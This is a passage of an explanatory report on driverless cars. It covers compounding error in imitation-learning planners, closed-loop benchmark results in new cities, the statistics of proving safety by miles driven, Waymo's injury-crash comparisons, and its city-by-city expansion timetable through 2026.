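Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast a planner's mistakes can add up over a drive. Let e be the chance that the planner makes a mistake in a situation from the human recordings, and T the number of decisions in the drive. The chance of at least one mistake is at most eT. In the worst case, the planner never recovers and gets up to T decisions wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is at most eT × T, or eT². If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be at most eT.

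With e = 0.0001 and T = 100 (ten seconds at ten decisions per second), eT² is 1 and eT is 0.01. The gap widens on longer drives, and at T = 1,000 the figures are 100 and 0.1.

The quadratic figure is an upper limit, but some problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. The formula for this example gives about 0.5 mistakes for the same e and T, half the limit and 50 times the linear figure.

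DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) addresses distribution shift by changing which situations the training data cover. The planner first learns from human driving. It then drives, and an expert labels the situations it reaches with the action a good driver would take. The developer adds these examples to the old ones, retrains the planner and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the data include the planner's usual mistakes and how to recover from them.

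The expected extra cost then grows in proportion to ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can soon correct any error, u stays small and the growth is linear in T. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u may be as large as T, and the limit is eT² again. Here e is the error rate in situations the planner itself reaches, which may be harder to keep low than the error rate on tidy human recordings.

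Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. The game was simple, but the result shows why more examples of good driving may not fix drift.

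In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved that plain imitation can also keep the growth of error linear in the length of the task if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the expert's action. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the model can represent that behaviour. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

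Steering is harder to copy than a button press because it can take any value in a range, and a model almost never matches it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances in these systems die out by themselves. The result applies to imitators that respond smoothly, with either no randomness or only simple random noise.

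In simulations from the same work, an imitator did better when it committed to several actions at a time or used a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. The researchers also proved that plain imitation works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. How quickly errors compound depends on the training method, the variety of the data and how easily the car can recover, so no single growth rate applies to driving in general.

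### New streets and disturbances in a closed-loop test

An open-loop test cannot reveal this kind of drift, and it may count a safe path as an error because the human driver chose another. Closed-loop tests avoid both problems. In one such test, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues ran five planners built for North American and Singaporean data on 1,182 recorded scenes from four German cities and San Francisco (*Shift & Drift*, July 2026). The planners received maps and the exact positions of other road users, so the benchmark tested decisions, not perception.

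In a separate test, the researchers disturbed the car's steering and acceleration. Some disturbances were independent from moment to moment, like vibration, while others persisted for about half a second, like a crosswind. The scores below combine safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules on a scale of 0 to 100. In these runs, other traffic was replayed from the recordings.

| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New streets | Familiar cities, strong persistent disturbance |
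|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 93 | 48 | 70 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84 | 34 | 43 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 93 | 37 | 63 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 37 | 53 |
| CaRL | Trial and error in simulation | 94 | 73 | 87 |
| Recorded human driver | | 96 | 91 | |

In familiar cities, four of the five planners scored within 4 points of one another, so a test there would not have shown most of the differences between them. The rule-based planner also lost almost half of its score on the new streets, mostly because it was too cautious. It avoided causing a collision in 89 per cent of the scenes, the same as CaRL, but covered only half of the human driver's distance, compared with 83 per cent for CaRL. Diffusion Planner avoided causing a collision in 79 per cent of the scenes. A drop in a combined score can therefore mean that the car is more dangerous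 or that it gets stuck.

The results of the disturbance test fit the theory of compounding error. Persistent disturbances hurt the imitation planners more than independent ones, although the planners' training had included some recovery from displaced positions. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted for several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. CaRL, which had trained throughout on the results of its own mistakes, lost only about 7 points. But its training also rewarded much the same things that the benchmark measures, and Canevaro and colleagues say they cannot yet separate the effects of these two differences in training.

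The effect of new streets is also hard to isolate because the new scenes contained far more pedestrians and cyclists than the familiar ones, and some took place in car parks and pedestrian areas. CaRL scored 86 in San Francisco and 58 in Munich, while the rule-based planner scored 78 in San Francisco and 27 in Sindelfingen, near Stuttgart. The higher scores in San Francisco might reflect American street layouts, but they might also reflect smaller crowds or more familiar driving habits.

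The researchers relaxed several scoring limits for the new streets. For instance, a car could go 3 metres outside the drivable area, instead of 0.3 metres, before it counted as a violation. Under the original limits, the recorded human drivers would have scored only about 65. The scores for familiar and new streets are therefore not quite comparable, and the planners' scores would probably have dropped more under the original limits.

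Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator. When the other vehicles reacted to the car instead of following their recorded paths, PLUTO's score on the new streets rose from 37 to 63. Recordings made from a car can omit people hidden behind other vehicles, so a simulated car that leaves the original path may drive through space that was occupied. Canevaro and colleagues used drone recordings to avoid this.

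### Recognizing unfamiliar scenes

A car would be safer in new places if it could detect unfamiliar scenes and then slow down or request help. One way to detect them is to train several models on the same driving data and compare their outputs. The models should mostly agree in familiar scenes, because the training examples constrain all of them, and are more likely to differ in unfamiliar ones.

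*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) used this idea in a method called robust imitative planning. Each model k scores a possible path y by how likely an expert would be to choose it in scene x, written log q_k(y | x). The variance of the scores across the models measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The cautious version of the planner chooses the path whose lowest score is highest. If three models score one path −1, −1 and −6 and another −3, −3 and −4, it takes the second, although two of the models score the first higher.

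The researchers trained planners in one town of the driving simulator CARLA, then tested them on unusual turns, hills and roundabouts that the town lacked. Using several models instead of one, the cautious planner raised the success rate from 74 to 87 per cent on the turns, from 70 to 88 per cent on the hills and from 20 to 42 per cent at the roundabouts. Disagreement between the models also gave a useful warning four seconds before a crash. When high disagreement triggered a request for an expert demonstration, the planner's success rate rose further as demonstrations accumulated.

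A version of this method did much worse at detecting shift on real traffic data. Malinin and colleagues tested whether its uncertainty scores could separate the Moscow scenes from those in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The results were between 51 and 53 per cent, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers suggest that traffic is hard to predict everywhere, since a driver at a junction may turn either way. A high uncertainty score may therefore reflect ordinary unpredictability rather than an unfamiliar place.

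The test was also stricter than necessary in one respect. A warning system only needs to react before the model makes an error, and a model trained on Moscow data handles many Tel Aviv scenes easily. Researchers are still working on detection. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), for example, proposes a method based on a model's internal gradients and evaluates it on the same Yandex data. Until such methods become reliable, a geofence is the more dependable safeguard, because a car can easily determine its position.

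### Research models and commercial fleets

The experiments show that driving models usually get worse in new conditions, but the size of the drop can't be applied directly to a commercial fleet. Lidar emits its own light, so nightfall should affect the perception of a fleet that uses it less than it affected Mallak and Maalouf's camera-only models. But models that use lidar can still get worse in new conditions, as the German-trained detectors did.

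A small amount of local data can recover much of the performance a model loses in new conditions. In object detection, training on ten labelled scenes recovered about four fifths of the loss, and a commercial fleet can record far more than that in a day. The experiments mostly test models with no local training, whereas a company can collect local data with safety drivers before it removes them. The results help explain why a company would prepare before operating in a new city, but they do not show how long the preparation must take.

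Maps may help less than their prominence in the debate suggests. The planners in *Shift & Drift* had maps of the new streets and perfect information about nearby road users, but still lost between 21 and 56 points. They struggled largely with how to behave among crowds, which a lane map does not record. The strong results from general image features suggest another solution, which is to train a model so broadly that it needs little local preparation. Wayve is trying to build such a model.

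Laboratory tests are also too short to measure the rare, serious failures that matter most for driverless service. *Shift & Drift* simulates 1,182 scenes of 15 seconds each, which is about five hours of driving, or roughly 100 miles at 20 miles per hour. If a commercial system had one serious failure per million miles in its home city and three per million in a new one, a test of this length would almost certainly show none in either place.

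## How many miles show that a car is safe, and whether they count in a new city

Commercial fleets drive far enough to record serious failures that short simulations miss. A company needs more miles to measure rarer failures. Those miles count for more in a new city if driving there closely resembles the driving already recorded.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the rate at which a record with no deaths would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 million miles without a death, a company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles.

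The average for US roads is already well below that. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. NHTSA's *First Half 2026 Traffic Deaths Hit Near-Record Low* estimates the current rate at 1.02, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles. If the fleet has one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the fleet needs about 465 million miles.

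It takes much longer to show that a fleet is somewhat safer than people. If h is the human death rate and r is the fleet's, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The first number sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and the second gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. A fleet 20 per cent safer than people would need to drive 11 billion miles to show it. For a fleet with half the human rate, the formula gives about 1.1 billion, because the gap between the rates is squared. These figures are rough. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that such models use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposed a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

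Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can measure its injury rate much sooner than its death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 161 million miles to show a 20 per cent reduction in injuries. It would need far fewer miles to show a larger reduction.

### Miles driven under different conditions

These calculations all assume that the rate stays constant. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher defends them as a check on overconfidence, because a claim without enough evidence even under that assumption is certainly too strong. But a great deal changes when a service moves to a new city, so the assumption may not hold there.

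Covariate shift alone can raise a fleet's crash rate. The overall rate is the average of the crash rates in each condition, weighted by that condition's share of the miles. Suppose the cars crash once per million miles in ordinary driving and once per 10,000 miles, or 100 times per million, in rare conditions. If the rare conditions make up 0.1 per cent of the miles, the overall rate is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or about 1.1 crashes per million miles. In a city where they make up 5 per cent, the rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.95, more than five times as high.

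The first city's record would give little warning of this. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles there without a death. Only 275,000 of those miles would be in the rare conditions, so the rule of three shows only that the death rate in them is below about 1 per 92,000 miles, a limit 1,000 times the national average. The evidence for snow is weaker still. Waymo states that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash rates nor the human rates it uses for comparison cover driving in snow.

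A company can use its driving records outside the geofence only if it estimates how often each driving condition occurs in the new area and shows that the crash rate in each condition stays the same. Otherwise, it has to drive more miles there.

### Estimating what a fleet has not yet seen

A company cannot weight conditions it has never thought of, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is the number of kinds of event seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If engineers have logged 10,000 unusual events, and 400 of those are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 400/10,000, or 4 per cent.

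To see why, we can remove one event at random from the log and check whether another of its kind remains. In 400 cases out of 10,000 none does, so the removed event would have been new. The next event on the road is in nearly the same position, so it has about the same chance of being new.

If the fleet meets one unusual event every 1,000 miles, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being a new kind, it will meet a new kind every 25,000 miles on average, or 40 in every million. Many of these may be harmless, because the estimate covers how often new kinds of event occur, not how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort events into kinds. Most importantly for a geofence, the estimate applies only to events from the same mix as the log, so the chance of something new could be much higher than 4 per cent in another city.

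Philip Koopman has argued that fixing failures one at a time may do little if the distribution of failures has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely rare kinds together make up much of the risk. For example, two fleets might each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first fleet's surprises are of 10 kinds, each occurring once per 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, it has almost certainly met all 10, and its engineers can fix them. The second fleet's surprises are of 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After the same distance, its engineers have fixed about 100 kinds and removed only 0.1 per cent of the risk.

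The second fleet would do better if each fix prevented many related failures, for example by teaching the car to stop for any large object. Koopman's argument is also about how quickly the risk falls, not how large it is to begin with. Waymo addresses the size of the risk by arguing that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many unusual situations.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the five metropolitan areas it analyses. Waymo reported on September 24 that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. There were 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer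 involving motorcyclists.

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between districts. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because it assumes people don't report 32 per cent of them to the police.

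| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (per cent) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 | 62–78 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 | 87–93 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 | 55–74 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84 | 71–92 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87 | 74–95 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 | 79–85 |

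The intervals are calculated from the published rates and mileages using the exact Poisson method. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark, which is treated as known.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. These make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and the Waymo is usually the vehicle in front.

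The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22 per cent of the total. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (95 per cent interval, 60 to 75). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

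Their method relies on judgement, and the mileage still came from Waymo because no other company published enough data for a comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticizes the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report their crashes but not their miles. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot calculate most companies' crash rates or monitor a large expansion.

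### Disputes about the comparison

Some critics think the human benchmark is too easy to beat. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it a "way too low" bar in its coverage of the IIHS study. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still be worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows the effect of adding them to current traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites its study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, its cars had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury. That comparison accounts for newer safety equipment but not for whether the human drivers were sober.

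The benchmark depends heavily on the area chosen. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Theirs covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and does not correct for unreported crashes. Without this correction, Waymo's benchmark would still be about 4.6, so most of the gap probably comes from geography and the weighting towards busier districts. Even against the lower benchmark, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had about 76 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, although their data included only five Waymo injury crashes there. The reduction for all reportable crashes in the city was 35 per cent.

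Unreported crashes don't explain the overall result either. Without the correction for them, the reduction in injury crashes across the five areas would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag comparison has no such correction and also shows an 82 per cent reduction.

Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 involved an empty car. They think this partly explains the low injury rate, but add that exposing fewer people may be a real benefit unless robotaxis increase traffic. Waymo notes that its figures include injuries to people outside the car. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the drop in airbag crashes is about as large as the drop in injury crashes.

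Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. Police data leave out untouched vehicles too, so the comparison is consistent, but the rule could hide harm caused by driverless cars that stop or move unexpectedly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A crash like this would not count if neither vehicle touched the Waymo, and the benchmark also excludes freeways.

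Finally, the figures combine several years of software and hardware. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Even so, the figures are better evidence about the service's past than about any new release. They also reflect the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars.

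### Deaths

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles to detect a difference. Its mileage has almost reached the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if the cars have been in no fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for lawyers and others, lists a fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo in San Francisco on January 19, 2025.

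The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for the fleet. Driverless Future objected that RAND counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, which overstates the human failure rate because one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes, however, understates it, because a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that one of its cars is in, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per mile.

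Teoh and colleagues' data allow a rough version of that comparison. On ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's published rates imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not obtain a police report in time. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 per cent of the time. The steep fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the data on fatal crashes alone are not yet enough to establish it.

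Simulation gives some further support. Waymo recreated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because the test used only crashes that people had caused, it could not reveal new kinds that only software would cause.

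### Whether the benefit held in later cities

Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and reached Austin and Atlanta later. Injury crashes in the two newest areas were 84 and 87 per cent below the human benchmark, so the safety benefit carried over to new cities. The software's crash rate was fairly steady, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human benchmark varied more than threefold. Most of the difference between the cities' percentages therefore comes from differences in how often human drivers crash.

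Early results from a new city can be misleading. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but that figure was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere between about an eighth of the human rate and almost four times it. In September 2025, Waymo had driven too few miles in Atlanta for any comparison (Waymo, 2025). It first included the city the following June (Waymo, 2026).

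Serious injuries take longer to assess. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had no such crashes there. In Atlanta, where it drove 8.6 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/8.6, or 0.35 crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.22, so Waymo's true rate there could still be higher than the human one. In Austin the bound is 0.14 against a benchmark of 0.17, which is only just enough to show a benefit. In Los Angeles it is 0.04 against 0.15, which is clear evidence of one.

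These successes are also a limited test of distribution shift. Waymo had prepared each city before it removed the safety drivers, so the results do not show how the software would have done without that work. The five areas have little snow, and the comparison excludes freeways and does not yet cover most of the 15 cities where Waymo now operates. Quartz (2026) reported a similar concern from analysts, who noted that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies. Tesla, for example, has announced 10 million robotaxi miles, but Kothari notes that it is unclear how many were supervised.

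People on both sides of the debate about how fast to expand compare driverless cars to drugs in a trial. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who calls the cars a "public health breakthrough" and likens them to a drug so effective that doctors end the trial early. He also quotes an author who argues that regulators would have stopped a drug trial after so many deaths. The second argument leaves out the comparison group, since a trial's monitors check whether patients do worse with the drug than without it. But the first depends on the treatment working equally well on patients unlike those in the trial.

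Waymo bases its case for expansion on its approval process rather than on applying one city's miles directly to another. Before each software release, the company checks the system against a set of safety criteria, and it later uses the crash record to test whether those checks work. On this view, good results in Austin and Atlanta are evidence that the process can show when the system is ready for a new city. Two cities are a small sample, and both have climates similar to those of the earlier cities, but this argument is sounder than counting Phoenix miles as evidence about Boston.

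## How Waymo moves from one city to the next

Waymo began 2026 with public driverless service in five US metropolitan areas and had 15 by mid-September. It follows much the same sequence of steps to prepare each city, so comparing the launches gives a rough measure of how hard a new city is. The comparison also helps separate the effect of unfamiliar streets from those of permits, fleet size and depots.

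### From the first drive to the first passenger

Waymo starts in a new city by having people drive a few of its cars. In London, these cars were on public roads by December 2025, according to LBC's *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis arrive in London ahead of 2026 UK launch*. Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) put their number at around 24 in late January, when they were mapping streets and collecting data. Waymo also tested its system on a closed course. Waymo (2026) reported in April that people had driven tens of thousands of miles in London, which had allowed it to train the software in a simulated version of the city.

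Waymo calls its high-definition map a "prior", meaning information the car has before its sensors add anything. The software uses the map as one more input alongside the cameras, lidar and radar. The map supplies details that the sensors may miss in poor visibility or at a complicated junction. It also leaves the onboard computer more capacity to process whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

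Simulation lets Waymo test rare events without waiting for them to happen on the road. The company prefers closed-loop simulation with traffic that reacts to the simulated car. A separate AI model, the Waymo Critic, flags poor driving in simulated and real trips, and engineers study the hardest cases.

Next, the car drives itself with a trained specialist behind the wheel. London reached this stage in April. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the main test as a comparison with a "proven baseline", presumably the system's record in cities it already serves. Engineers look for local features that explain any differences, and refine the software where necessary.

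Before the specialist leaves the car, Waymo considers the results of several evaluation methods and the judgement of experts. Its employees then take the first driverless rides. Members of the public follow by invitation, and later anyone can hail a car. While it prepares, Waymo also works with local police and fire services so that they know how to deal with a driverless car.

Waymo repeats some of these steps inside cities it already serves. When it opened Dallas to everyone in August, it was still running driverless tests at the Love Field airport terminals. It also planned driverless tests on the city's freeways, as the last step before carrying passengers on them.

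### What carries over and what Waymo learns again

Most of the driving software carries over from one city to the next. Waymo puts its local refinements into regular software releases, so a refinement made for Atlanta can improve driving in Houston. Waymo has to make a new map for each city, and may need to adapt the software to local road layouts, rules and driving habits. Each city also needs its own depots, cleaning crews and contacts with the emergency services.

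Waymo says these local differences are "becoming fewer with every city". That is plausible because the more cities the training data cover, the less often a new one contains something unseen. The Good-Turing estimate falls as a log of events grows for the same reason. But Waymo didn't report in its announcement how many differences it found or how much software it changed. The trend could also reflect the choice of cities, since Dallas and Houston have more in common with Phoenix than London does.

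### The timetable

The table below covers Waymo's preparation for its current services and leaves out Google's tests in some of these cities years earlier. Dashes mark steps without a reliable date.

| City | Testing began | Driverless driving began | First public driverless rides | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 |
| San Francisco | – | 2022 | 2022 | June 2024 |
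| Los Angeles | – | 2023 | 2023 | November 2024 |
| Austin | – | by 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Atlanta | – | – | 2025 | 2025 |
| Miami | Early 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 15, 2026 |
| Orlando | 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | February 24, 2026 | April 15, 2026 |
| Dallas | 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | February 24, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
| Houston | 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | February 24, 2026 | August 20, 2026 |
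| San Antonio | 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | February 24, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| Nashville | 2025 | – | April 7, 2026 | June 25, 2026 |
| Denver | September 2025 | Summer 2026 | September 1, 2026 | Not by late October |
| San Diego | Early 2025 | Summer 2026 | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| Tampa | – | Summer 2026 | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| Las Vegas | Early 2025 | Summer 2026 | September 14, 2026 | Not by late October |

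LBC dates the Phoenix launch to 2018, when Waymo began its paid service there, mostly with specialists still in the cars.

The last stage before public service has become much shorter. The time from the first driverless driving to driverless rides for the general public was about three years in Phoenix and about two months in Miami. Waymo (2026) announced on July 8 that driverless driving would soon start in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. Waymo had public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa 55 days after the announcement, and in Las Vegas after 68 days.

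The stage with a person at the wheel has not clearly become shorter. Miami and Denver each took about a year from the start of testing to the first public ride. San Diego and Las Vegas took longer, counting from early 2025, when they were first in line among ten new cities for manual testing, according to Highways News' *Waymo driverless vehicles heading to Tokyo*. But some of those early visits may have been short trials. The Robot Report noted that Waymo announced both cities as future markets only in November 2025, ten months before service opened there.

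Waymo's faster expansion therefore comes in large part from preparing many cities at once. The number of launches per year is the number of cities in preparation divided by the years each one takes. If each city takes a year, preparing ten at a time gives ten launches a year, even if no single city becomes easier to prepare. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) described four launches on one day in February as the first time the company had opened several cities together.

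Published counts of Waymo's cities differ because they use different dates and definitions. On September 1, Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) counted 14 cities with public riders. The same day, Herger's *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver* (2026) counted 15 fleets, probably including Las Vegas, where the public could not yet ride. Las Vegas opened on September 14, bringing Waymo's own total to 15. At the end of October, anyone could hail a ride in 13 cities, because Waymo was still admitting riders by invitation in Denver and Las Vegas.

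### Snow and ice

Denver is Waymo's main test of winter driving. The driverless service opened there after a year of testing, with an initial area of 60 square miles, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo designed its sixth-generation system with snowier roads in mind and trained it in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York.

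Snow covers lane markings and kerbs, and falling flakes reflect lidar pulses. A stored map helps when the markings are hidden because it records where the lanes are. It helps less when ploughed snow has narrowed the street and other drivers follow the wheel tracks instead of the lanes.

Snow also lengthens stopping distances. A car needs about v²/(2μg) to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the grip between tyre and road, and g is 9.8 m/s². At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, it stops in about 13 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and in about 46 metres on packed snow with μ = 0.2. If the sensors show that the road is snowy, the change is a covariate shift, and the software can learn to leave more room from examples of snowy driving. Thin ice that looks like a wet road is closer to concept shift, because the car needs a different speed even though the road looks the same.

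The Denver launch shows that Waymo considered the city ready, but public service began in September, before the service's first winter. Waymo can also operate through the winter without driving in every storm, since it can suspend rides for a few hours. A good first year would show that the operational design domain includes winter in a snowy city, but only records of trips on snow-covered streets would show how well the car drives on them.

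Other cold cities are further behind. Waymo announced Detroit, Las Vegas and San Diego in the same week, but only the two warm cities were open by the autumn of 2026. Waymo aims to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. Winter may explain some of this delay, but so may Canadian approvals in Toronto or a decision to use scarce cars elsewhere first.

### Driving on the left in Tokyo and London

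Driving on the left is a clear concept shift for software trained in the United States. On an empty two-way street, the correct path moves to the other side of the road. A right turn crosses oncoming traffic, and the car must check for approaching vehicles in different places. A map or country setting can specify which rule applies, but the software still needs training to apply it around other road users.

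In Tokyo, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu were preparing to drive Waymo's cars manually through seven central wards from April 2025 (The Robot Report, 2025). The cars later began to drive themselves, supervised by trained Nihon Kotsu crews. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* describes the cars handling narrow neighbourhood roads and dense crowds, and sets 2027 as the target for driverless public rides. Waymo says the target depends on government approval as well as on validating its technology and operations, which it was still doing in September 2026.

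Even on that schedule, Tokyo would take at least 20 months to go from the first manual driving to the first public ride, about as long as San Diego took if its preparation began in early 2025. Waymo has reached the supervised stage in Tokyo despite left-hand traffic, but that doesn't show how often the crew had to intervene.

London is at an earlier stage. *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (Leggett, 2026) reported that after about four months of manual driving, the cars had begun to drive themselves with specialists at the wheel. In January, Waymo was aiming for full operation in the last quarter of the year. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026) pointed out that no driverless permit had been issued by mid-September, although a company timetable had promised commercial service that month.

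British law explains some of this delay. Fortune (2025) reported that small driverless pilots could begin in spring 2026, but that a wider roll-out would have to wait for the Automated Vehicles Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027. Britain opened the permit route for pilots in May, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) found that it was still unused in early September. The criteria for consent in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) include congestion, accessibility and passenger safeguarding as well as road danger, so a car that drove perfectly on the left could still fail to win approval.

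### New York

Waymo did not get past supervised testing in New York. Its city permit covered eight vehicles in Manhattan south of 112th Street and in part of Brooklyn, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. A specialist sat behind the wheel at all times. The state and city permits expired on March 31, 2026, and the tests ended. Gizmodo described Mayor Zohran Mamdani as non-committal about what would follow.

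The city's transport department had received no reports of collisions involving the eight cars, according to West Side Spirit's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*. This is weak evidence that the software was ready, because eight cars cover little distance compared with the fleets in Waymo's safety data, and a specialist could step in before a mistake became a crash. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* places the project in the early phase when Waymo tests the technology and maps the streets.

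The law stopped Waymo before it could find out whether its technology was ready for New York, so the city is a poor example of a place where only the law prevents driverless service. Without permits, the company cannot collect the local driving data that might show whether New York's traffic is a serious problem. Dense traffic alone does not rule out driverless service, since Waymo's cars already carry passengers through central San Francisco.

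### Permits, cars and maps as rival explanations

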